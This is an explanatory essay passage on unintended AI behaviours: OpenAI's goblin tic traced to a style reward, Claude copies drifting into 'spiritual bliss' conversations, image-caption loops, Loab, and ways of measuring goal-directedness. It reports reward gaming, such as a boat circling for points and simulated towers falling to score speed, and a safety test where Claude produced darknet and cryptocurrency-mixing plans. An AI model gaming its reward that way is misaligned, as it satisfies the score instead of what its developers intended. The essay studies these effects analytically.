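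GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, whether or not GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses are counted. This is the clearest sign that the tendency no longer depended on the prompt OpenAI had used when rewarding it.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* prints the full text, which bans the tic words and mentions of any other creature unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public when OpenAI posted the file on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI published its explanation the same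 week. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI supplied a command for starting Codex without the instruction.

People outside OpenAI who looked for goblins got mixed results. Arena, a website that evaluates AI models, did not use OpenAI's instruction and saw goblins become more common in its own traffic. The rise was most noticeable outside high-thinking mode, according to *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about gremlins and goblins* (2026). *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an hour of tests that found almost none. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. It never answered "goblin" when asked for a favourite word that starts with G and ends with N, although the older GPT-5.2 did so eight times out of ten.

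The tester took this as evidence that training from human feedback was not the cause, then accepted OpenAI's explanation when it appeared. The tests had used high reasoning and mostly asked for one-word answers, which leave no room for a metaphor. OpenAI had found the habit in metaphors, so counting one-word answers provides little evidence about it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, so we can't tell whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked.

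### Why goblins in the first place

OpenAI's feedback loop begins with rewarded answers that already contain the tic, so it explains how goblins became more common but not why the playful style included goblins rather than other creatures. A reward can only reinforce a word that the model sometimes writes, just as DeepMind's walker could only learn from a hurdle that it sometimes cleared.

The word may have come from text written by people. NDTV Profit's *Ghost In The Code* points to the association between nerdiness and fantasy fiction or role-playing games. Programmers have also long blamed faults on gremlins, and a reply to pants2 suggests that such metaphors are useful because they convey hidden, unpredictable trouble in one word. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but neither is supported by a count.

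OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, andreea replies that internet culture may still have provided the vocabulary. The objection is sound, because the uneven spread is evidence about what amplified the word, not about where it came from.

ChatGPT users were already noticing goblins in April 2025, months before a blog post nicknamed GPT-5 a "research goblin". Some readers wondered whether the habit came from that post, but the timing rules this out. OpenAI says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1, and links to a user thread about what ChatGPT calls people.

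OpenAI could narrow the question by giving the Nerdy prompt to a saved copy of the model from before the Nerdy training and counting how often each creature appears in its answers. If goblins were already more common than the others, the preference would have come from earlier training. If several creatures were about equally common, goblins may have become more frequent by chance early in the Nerdy training, and repeating it with different random seeds might produce a model that favours another creature, such as badgers.

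## Conversations and image chains that settle into the same patterns

OpenAI's goblins may have spread partly because the company trained later models on earlier models' answers. A system's output can also become its next input while its weights stay fixed, as when two chatbots talk to each other or a program repeatedly captions a picture and draws a new one from the caption. Some of these chains reach similar results from different starting points. Nobody has published a count of how often Loab appeared, but researchers have run chains like these hundreds of times and counted the results.

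### How a small bias can decide the outcome

An attractor is a state that a repeated process tends to reach from many starting points. As an invented example, suppose we score a chatbot's messages for enthusiasm from 0 to 100. The model's own default is 80, but it mostly matches the message it is answering:

score of the reply = 0.9 × score of the last message + 0.1 × 80

If a message scores 50, the reply scores 53, and few readers would notice the difference. But if two copies of the model answer each other, the rule applies to every message, and the distance to 80 shrinks by a tenth each time.

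| Score of the first message | After 1 reply | After 10 replies | After 30 replies | After 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.0 | 55.6 | 77.0 | 79.6 |
| 50 | 53.0 | 69.5 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| 95 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

The starting scores differ by 85 points, but after 50 replies the conversations are within about half a point of each other.

Another kind of bias pushes towards extremes. Suppose each reply is a tenth further from 50 than the message before it. A conversation that starts at 55 reaches 100 after 25 replies, while one that starts at 45 drops to 0. This process has two attractors, one at each end of the scale. The starting points that lead to an attractor are called its basin.

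To find an attractor, researchers have to start chains at different points and check whether they converge. A chain that starts at 80 and stays there is weak evidence of an attractor, because a program that copied every message exactly would stay there too.

### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a similar pattern in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) Anthropic's researchers had two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". The researchers analysed the words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

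In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own nature. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness. Many contained Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages that were mostly empty space. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it emerged without intentional training for it. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the person who set up the experiments recalls that basically all the conversations followed this course, differing in flavour and in exactly where they ended.

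The 90 to 100 per cent figure is for discussions of consciousness. For the spiritual themes, the system card says only "most". "Consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts, about 96 times in each on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. Emoji use varied more. A spiral emoji appeared about 3,000 times, an average of 15 per conversation, but 2,725 of those uses were in a single conversation, and five out of six conversations had none.

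When the researchers let the copies end the conversation, the copies did so after about 7 turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks, but had not reached the spiritual language or the emoji.

The same state also appeared in automated safety tests, in which the model had a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 per cent of those conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, the model began with plans for darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing and ended with short lines about a gateless gate and a pathless path.

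### Different endings in later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment with several generations of Claude for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Each model had 200 conversations with a copy of itself, again lasting 30 turns and opening with some version of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Anthropic then classified the topics and the endings.

| Model | A common ending | Share of conversations |
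|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss, with capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation | 55 per cent |

The spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. The 32 per cent figure doesn't show that it was already declining in Opus 4.1, because the earlier "most" described the themes of Opus 4's conversations, not this stricter category of ending.

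The topics also changed between models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, usually about its own experience. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself. The average number of emoji per conversation ranged from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

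In some conversations, the two copies began by inventing a small task or question but dropped it within a few turns. They then either tried to end the conversation or started repeating themselves. So the newer models' conversations still settled into a few patterns, but different ones from the older models'.

### Debates between models

Anthropic studied only its own models and sorted their conversations into categories. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared seven models from several developers and tried to measure convergence numerically. They used 20 topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. In the main experiment, two participants debated for 20 turns, one told to believe a view in favour and the other a view against. The participants were sometimes copies of one model and sometimes different models.

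A separate program converted each message into 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings had similar numbers. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic, because otherwise the measurements would mostly show which messages shared a topic, such as zoos. They treated the final message as the conversation's endpoint.

When each model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started in a shared region and moved towards regions that differed by model. The same pattern appeared when both participants had neutral roles, and when the researchers used a different program to produce the numbers. They repeated some debates with three random seeds and got similar endpoints.

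The main measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the average squared distance of the model's own endpoints from their centre. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, including the score for Claude Opus 4.5, which had only 10-turn conversations with itself.

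But this score is always above 1 if the endpoints vary at all. Suppose two models each have endpoints at 0 and 2 on a line. Each has a spread of 1, and the average squared distance between the two sets is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2. Two models with the same endpoints therefore score 2, which is higher than four of the eight real scores.

A standard clustering score gives better evidence. It runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for tighter and more distinct groups. In a two-dimensional version of the data, the score was 0.07 when the researchers grouped the endpoints by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. The model therefore detectably influenced where a debate ended, though the groups overlapped heavily.

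The debates didn't all converge either. Between the first turn and the last, the spread across topics shrank for three models and grew for the other five, whereas in the enthusiasm example it would always shrink. Ko and Geiping describe the endpoints as broad regions rather than single points, so they use "attractor" more loosely than in that example.

They also measured how far each model moved towards its partner when two different models debated. Suppose one model ends at 0 and another at 10 when each debates a copy of itself. If the first ends at 3 when they debate each other, it has moved 0.3 of the way towards its partner. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Haiku also commented on the conversation itself more than the other models did, and its partners did so more often with it than with their own copies.

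The tone became friendlier as the debates went on. Another language model scored each message for agreement with the one before it, and the average rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the last few. Rebuttals became rarer, although the two participants had usually been told to argue opposite sides.

### Pictures redrawn from their captions

Among experiments with counted results, the closest to Loab is in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025). It joined the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a sentence, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. The loop ran for 100 rounds without anyone intervening.

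To get varied starting points, the team wrote a program that repeatedly replaced the least unusual of 100 sentences with a more unusual one. They ran each of the final 100 sentences at seven settings for the randomness of the descriptions, which gave 700 runs. One run started with a prime minister reading strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, then to grander versions of the library, and ended with a luxurious red room.

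Many runs ended with similar scenes, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". They sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, but their method puts every description into some group, and they chose the number of groups with a rule of thumb. When they analysed each randomness setting separately, they found 14 to 20 groups. Some groups, such as sports and action, are broad. Hintze and colleagues write in the abstract that all the runs reached nearly identical pictures, but these groups don't support a claim that strong.

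More randomness made the descriptions change more from one round to the next, but at every setting the size of the changes levelled off after about 20 rounds. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports that in loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched to a different generic scene several hundred rounds later.

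The team then tried four image generators with four describing models, running each of the 16 pairs 40 times. These loops also ended in clusters of similar pictures. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the content changed per round, and the choice of image generator accounted for 0.2 per cent.

### Why the chains settle

One explanation is that repetition amplifies a small bias. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the Claude conversations with chains of AI-made pictures that turn into caricatures. In Ko and Geiping's summary of his argument, each copy of Claude responds with a slightly more positive tone than the other's, and the effect builds up over many turns.

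Mythos Preview provides some support for this. Anthropic found that it tended to wind down conversations with people earlier than they expected. Most of its conversations with a copy of itself ended in attempts to conclude. This ordinary habit seems to have dominated the conversation when both participants had it.

Chains of people show a similar effect. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which each person learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. The answers drifted towards simple forms, such as a straight rising line, whatever relationship the first person had seen.

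But biases don't always keep growing. When Ko and Geiping gave both participants neutral roles, each model settled at its own level of support for the topics instead of becoming steadily more extreme. That looks more like the chatbot with a default of 80 than the one that runs to the end of the scale. The conversation with 2,725 spirals looks more like the second. A stronger test would measure the bias in single replies, use it to predict where a long conversation should end, and then run the conversation.

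Amplification also doesn't explain where the bias came from. For chatbots, one proposal is that it comes from how developers train the assistant's character. Ko and Geiping report that the blogger nostalgebraist argues developers never fully defined this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. Without a person to respond to, it may fall back on whatever its training reinforced most.

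The change between Claude generations fits this view. Anthropic used the same basic set-up for each model, so the different endings must come at least partly from the models. But successive models can differ in their training text and in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that character training caused the change. Anthropic says it did not intend to train the spiritual behaviour, but training could still have caused it by accident, as with the reward that favoured goblins. To test the effect of character training, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with it and one without, and let each talk to itself.

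Hintze suspects that the image loops settle into the same patterns because of the pictures used to train the models. He told Scimex that those pictures share "what we take pictures of". This is plausible because lighthouses and grand interiors are popular subjects, but his team did not test it by training models on different pictures. The instructions may also have contributed, since the describing model was told in every loop to use "vivid, artistic terms", which could favour dramatic scenes. Repeating the loops with a plainer instruction would show how much that mattered.

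The rule that forced Opus 4 to keep answering was also part of the cause, since the model usually avoided the spiritual ending when it could stop. Anthropic saw something similar when a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi". The model made up long stories, different each time, but its replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". This happened even though the user added no enthusiasm for the model to amplify.

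However, having an endless conversation without a task can't fully explain these patterns. Opus 4 sometimes reached the spiritual state during tests that gave it a task, and different models ended differently under the same rules. Most likely, the rules of the exchange let a bias build up, and the model's training determines which bias it has.

### What this means for Loab

The image loops show that a generator can return to the same kind of picture without a person steering it there. This makes it more plausible that Loab kept appearing in combined pictures for reasons other than just which pictures Swanson chose. If the model had an attractor near Loab's face, a diluted version of her could drift back towards it, while a celebrity's face could drift away.

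But Swanson started from a picture of Loab, so an attractor and simple copying would give the same result, as they do when the enthusiasm example starts at 80. Hintze and colleagues' chains began with 100 different scenes, and nobody picked which pictures to continue with.

Swanson put pictures directly into the generator and kept adding new ones, whereas Hintze and colleagues' loops turned each image into a short written description before generating the next. The model that wrote the descriptions, a step absent from Swanson's account, influenced their results much more than the image generator did. Their loops also settled on broad, mostly pleasant types of scene, such as lighthouses, which is a much less specific tendency than drawing one particular woman.

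A direct test would start image chains from 100 portraits that look nothing like Loab, using the same model as Swanson. A program would choose all the pictures to combine, and none would contain her. If her face appeared in many chains, it would be an attractor. If it appeared only in chains that began with a picture of her, the model was probably just carrying her features forward.

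## What the cases share and where they differ

An attractor could have made Loab recur without any reward, much as lighthouses did in the image chains. We therefore have to judge a result's cause separately from how often it recurs. Asking the same five questions about every case helps us do this and also shows which explanations nobody has tested.

### Five questions for every case

Here, a score is any number a program uses to favour some behaviours over others, such as a reward, a fitness measure or a picture's similarity to a prompt. A score selects a behaviour if the program keeps or strengthens that behaviour because of its effect on the score.

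The question about blocked routes comes from work on what makes something an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. This adaptation can happen through further training or within the finished system. When the hiders locked the ramps away, training eventually gave the seekers another way in, but only after hundreds of millions more games. A finished seeker with fixed weights might have kept pushing at a locked ramp. The table therefore shows whether training or the finished system adapted.

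| Case | Did a known score select it? | When did selection act? | Would changing the score remove it? | Does it adapt if its route is blocked? | Across what is it stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runners' jumps and turns | Yes, forward speed | Training | Not tested | Finished runners cope with new courses | Seeds, for the walker and quadruped |
| Humanoid's arm movements | Unclear | Training, if at all | Not tested | Not tested | Gaits varied between seeds; no count of arm movements |
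| Sims's falling towers | Yes, average ground speed | Simulated evolution | Yes | Evolution found other movements | Not counted |
| Boat circling the lagoon | Yes, game points | Training | Not tested | Not tested | Lap after lap; other seeds not reported |
| Hide-and-seek shelters and ramps | Yes, who could see whom | Training | Probably: agents rewarded for exploring built no shelters | Further training found new routes | A modified game gave a similar sequence |
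| CoinRun agent's run to the right | Yes, a reward for the coin | Training | Not tested, but moving some coins in training greatly reduced it | Finished agent avoids obstacles but generally ignores a moved coin | Seeds and new levels |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Probably, a reward for a nerdy style | Training, then perhaps imitation | No published counts | Not tested | Prompts and successive models, but not every personality |
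| Loab's first portraits | None known | Generation, if the software used CLIP guidance | Not tested | Not tested | Several pictures from one prompt |
| Loab in later crosses | None known | Between pictures, if Swanson favoured her | Not tested | Reported to return after fading | Many crosses, without a count |
| Claude's conversations with itself | None known | None known | No known score to change | Sometimes reached the same state despite a set task | Conversations, but not model generations |
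| Image chains | None known | None known | No known score to change | Not tested | Starting sentences and pairs of models |

Only Sims changed the score and saw the behaviour stop. For example, nobody has reported retraining the boat with targets that do not reappear after being hit.

### A selected gait and an unchecked output

The main difference is that a runner's gait persisted through training because the runner earned reward by using it, whereas Loab, as far as anyone has shown, is a recurring result of steering an already trained model with prompts whose outputs nobody had checked.

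A runner that often tripped would have lost reward, but nothing tested Loab's face in a similar way. The image model's developers presumably looked at many finished pictures, but they are very unlikely to have tried a negative prompt for an invented company's logo.

The distinction could still hold if a reward had shaped the general style of Swanson's software, for example because its developers had tuned it on people's ratings of pictures. Loab would be a selected output only if the raters had seen pictures like her and preferred them. A record of such ratings would put her in the same group as the runners.

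### Stable in different ways

In the two best-known cases, the accident seems to have been more stable than the selected behaviour, though you might expect the reverse. The selected gaits of DeepMind's humanoid varied a lot between training runs, while Swanson reported that Loab, the accident, kept coming back.

These are different kinds of stability. Heess and colleagues changed the random seed of the training run, which gave them a new network each time. Swanson generated new pictures from what seems to have been one finished network. A single trained humanoid probably also ran in much the same way on every attempt, because its policy no longer changed. Nobody is known to have retrained Swanson's generator from a different seed, and a retrained copy might produce a different face from the same prompt, or no face at all.

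The humanoid's gait and the Loab images may both be stable within one trained system. The gait varied between training runs, and we don't know whether the Loab images would.

The humanoid's running style varied because its reward set how well it had to run but left much of the style open. Conversely, two image generators could share an odd output that no score had favoured, because they learned from similar pictures or use the same text encoder. If Loab did turn up in several independently trained models, that would be a reason to examine their data and text encoders, but not evidence of a hidden reward.

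Unexpected results can recur or vary, whether or not a known reward was involved. The planar walker's jumps and the humanoid's gaits both had a known reward, but the jumps appeared reliably across seeds and the gaits varied. The lighthouses in the image chains kept appearing with no known reward. A sixth finger in a single generated picture usually has no reward behind it either, but it disappears with the next seed. Recurrence is therefore very weak evidence of whether something was selected by a score.

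### Features that the reward ignores

The humanoid's arm movements are hard to classify under this distinction, because training acts on the whole gait at once. If a runner moves its legs well and its arms pointlessly, the reward for the leg movements also strengthens the arm movements, which persist without contributing to the reward.

So it is better to ask about selection one feature at a time. The reward selected for fast forward movement. It also selected for the flailing only if flailing raised the reward, and no one has reported the experiment with locked arms that would show this. If the arms made no difference, the flailing would resemble Loab in that no score favoured either of them.

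Even if the arm movements were useless, the two cases would still differ somewhat. The arms were present in every scored attempt, and the effort penalty applied to them. If their movements had caused falls, training would have strongly discouraged them. A useless gait feature is one that didn't lower the reward enough for training to remove it, whereas nobody is known to have scored Loab's face in any way.

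### A reward whose effects spread

In the goblin case, the reward is known, but OpenAI applied it only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. It therefore didn't directly reward the goblins in ordinary answers.

The ordinary goblins can be described as selected, because a reward is probably part of their history, or as a side effect, because no reward favoured them where they appeared. Both descriptions are accurate, and a developer needs both. The reward explains how the habit grew, while shared weights and reused answers explain how it spread.

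The case also shows a weakness in the question about changing the score, because a behaviour can survive a change of reward even if that reward started it. If a developer deletes the reward but trains the next model on old answers full of goblins, the goblins will continue, and it will look as if the reward had never mattered.

### When generation optimises a score

CLIP guidance causes the opposite difficulty, because the score is used after training, while the program generates an image. If Swanson's software used CLIP guidance, the program adjusted the first portraits of Loab to improve their score.

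But many other pictures would have been just as unlike the prompt, so something else must have determined which one appeared, such as the starting noise or the kinds of picture the model tends to make. Loab's red cheeks would then be like a runner's arm position that doesn't lower its reward.

Generating a guided picture also leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas a runner's successful attempt changes its weights and makes similar attempts more likely. Each new picture starts again from noise. If the same face appears again, it's because the same weights and a similar score produced it again, not because it scored well the first time.

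Sorting the cases into "optimised" and "not optimised" is too coarse, because a program optimised something in every case, even if it was only a network's predictions of noise. We learn more by asking what the score measured, whether the feature we care about affected the score, and whether the result changed what the system did later. The runner's score measured forward movement, its speed affected that score, and the result changed what it did later. For Loab under CLIP guidance, the score measured similarity to a prompt. Her cheeks probably did not affect that score, and the result did not change what the system did later.

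### Measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to measure whether a system pursues a goal, which is closely related to whether it adapts when its route is blocked. Many start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the idea that we may describe a system as having beliefs and goals when that helps us predict it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises this as the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent.

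In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned the idea into a calculation that compares goals with "devices". Langosco and colleagues later made a similar comparison for paths in small grids.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a proposed goal improves our predictions of a system's actions:

goal-directedness = average log probability of the actions under the best goal-based model − average log probability under random guessing

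In the goal-based model, the system favours actions that serve the goal and is otherwise as random as possible. The researchers adjust how strongly it favours those actions, because a system can have a goal and still pursue it clumsily.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two directions.

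A CoinRun-like agent might always go right at such a junction. If the coin is always on the right, the goals "get the coin" and "go right" both score 0.69. If the coin is on the left half the time, "get the coin" scores 0 and "go right" still scores 0.69. The measure distinguishes the two goals only if we watch the agent in situations where they lead to different actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that true goals might be the ones that still predict behaviour when conditions change.

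Their measure also depends on what we think the goal might be about. At one extreme, any system that always gives the same output for the same input can look perfectly directed towards its own outputs. They therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The same problem would affect an image generator with a fixed seed, which would get the top score for making Loab or any other picture it happened to make.

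A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since avoidance can be as predictable as pursuit. By that standard, a program using CLIP guidance with a negative weight could count as strongly directed away from its prompt, because its changes reliably lower the image's similarity to the prompt. Authors disagree about whether such a simple feedback system is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say that thermostats only behave as if they were agents. Even if we count the guided generator as an agent, its goal would be to avoid the logo, not to draw Loab.

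### Ability, persistence and useless keys

A system can fail to reach a goal because it isn't pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these with a different formula:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

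Researchers asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely, and estimated each model's abilities from separate, simpler tasks. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model should reach 18 given its measuring skill, but it builds one of 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. Most of the models, which were current in early 2025, scored below 1. They often took too few measurements when measuring was one step of a larger task, but took more when it was the whole task.

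We can apply the formula roughly to the CoinRun agent. It got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, against 55.50 per cent for a program that moved at random, mostly to the right. If the agent could have reached every coin, its score for pursuing the coin is 3.63 / 44.50, or about 0.08. The definition uses a slightly different baseline, which picks all actions at random. Still, the low score fits an agent that had the skill to reach coins but hardly used it to pursue them.

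Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence. In one task, the model's tower fell down when it reached a certain height, and the model could give up or start again. They also counted how many times a model chose to measure one block before answering. They warn that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may only reflect this repetition. Similarly, the boat's endless laps don't show whether it could have done anything else.

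Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mistakes in action*, a paper about living things, that goal-directed actions have to occur when required and not at other times, and that markers for a goal, not the goal itself, start and stop these actions. This fits the CoinRun agent well if running right served as its marker for the coin, since that marker was reliable in training but not afterwards.

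*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a similar failure. The language model collected a key whenever it needed one to open a door on the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. They suggest it had learned from its training text that keys help in games. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change how well it did, so it wasn't simply repeating a fixed route.

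They also tried to change the model's internal picture of the grid by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a version in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer of the network had no effect. Doing it in all the layers at once changed the model's choices, but only at certain points in the text. So they have not shown that the model uses the map that the probes found to make its choices.

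### Why an attractor can look like a goal

*Mind Everywhere* presents a framework for describing goal-directedness in biology and other fields. It lists persistence and plasticity among the signs of goal-directedness. Persistence means working towards a goal for a long time despite difficulties, and plasticity includes reaching the goal from different starting points.

An attractor can produce much the same pattern without a score that selects the endpoint. A marble in a bowl, for example, reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. The image chains reached similar scenes from very different sentences, and some of Claude's conversations drifted into spiritual language even when the model had another task.

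Some philosophers treat goals and attractors as related. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe goals as temporary attractors in the way an organism senses and moves. But they tie goals to the organism's efforts to sustain itself, and two chatbots exchanging emoji aren't doing that in the same sense.

The problem also matters for practical tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades an AI system's purpose, partly by whether its goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A conversation that always drifts to the same subject could look stable by this standard. To tell a goal from a drift, a tester would need to change which actions lead to the endpoint and see whether the system switched to the new ones, which a system that was only drifting would not be expected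 to do.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, partly because we can always describe a goal more finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a test that distinguishes two of these goals leaves others possible. Similarly, "reach the end wall" seemed a good description of the CoinRun agent's goal until the researchers made the wall permeable.

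They also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in so many ways that no common sign of it exists. But their test used raw weights, while the probes in the grid experiment used a network's activity as it worked and recovered rough positions and short plans. The negative result therefore doesn't rule out every internal test.

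Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing measures may be useful tools within their limits. Biologists face a similar choice. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) distinguish whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether talk of goals helps to explain it. They say that such talk can be shorter than a full account of the mechanism but may leave out critical details. "The boat is after points" is a good short prediction of this kind, and we can use it without assuming anything about what is inside the boat's network.

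The comparison between the runners and Loab holds even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right, because it doesn't depend on whether either system has a goal. A researcher can train a runner again with a different reward to test whether the original reward made its gait more likely.

### What calling them emergent tells us

The designers did not specify or demonstrate the key feature in any of the table's cases, so all of them are emergent in that sense. Some are less clear-cut because the designers' choices encouraged the feature. For example, OpenAI asked for playful language, and its model produced mentions of goblins. DeepMind built gaps into the track, and its agents learned to jump over them.

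Fewer cases are emergent in the sense that nobody predicted them. The falling towers, the circling boat and Loab surprised people, but DeepMind had hoped for something like the jumps, and the shelters did not surprise the hide-and-seek team.

Most of the cases might be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, meaning that the result can be derived only by simulation, but nobody has proved this for any of them. The answer also depends on which result we mean. We can show with a few lines of arithmetic that a tall pole gains speed by falling, so we don't need a simulation to see why towers scored well. But we may need one to find out whether a particular population would evolve towers.

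When people use "emergent" to mean "unpredicted", the word describes only the observer's surprise, which is a good reason not to use it that way. The other senses don't depend on surprise. For example, anyone can read the formula for the walker's reward and see that it has no term for jumping.

The sceptic is right that calling both the runner's jump and Loab's face emergent doesn't explain them. The word means that nobody put them there on purpose, but a developer who wants to remove one of them needs to know what caused it.

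### What to change

If a reward selected an unwanted behaviour, the remedy is to change the reward or the environment and train again. Sims changed how he measured speed, and the hide-and-seek team closed off the arena and penalised agents that left it. In CoinRun, moving just a few coins during training made a large difference. Further training may not remove every trace of the old reward, though. Brown and Young's agents still favoured features of their first target after they were trained on a different one.

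To prevent an output like Loab, a developer would start with the sampling method, which is how the program produces a picture from the trained model. The developer could limit negative weights, change how the software applies them, or check the pictures before showing them to anyone, all without retraining the model. If the model itself links a certain kind of face with gore, the developer would have to change the training data and retrain, or correct the link with further training.

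Chains of outputs are even simpler to fix, because someone can change the rules of the exchange. When Anthropic's researchers let two copies of Claude end their conversation, the copies usually did so before the spiritual language began.

Fixing the goblin problem took several remedies. One of them, the instruction in Codex's prompt, treated the symptom, although the likely cause was a reward. A remedy can therefore work without identifying the cause. Similarly, if Loab disappeared when someone turned off negative weights, we would know that the weights were needed to produce her, but not why the model produced that particular face.

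It makes sense to start looking for the cause with the easiest tests. A developer can vary the seeds, prompts and sampling settings of a finished model in an afternoon. Searching the training records for a score that favoured the output takes longer, and training two copies with different rewards or data can be very expensive.
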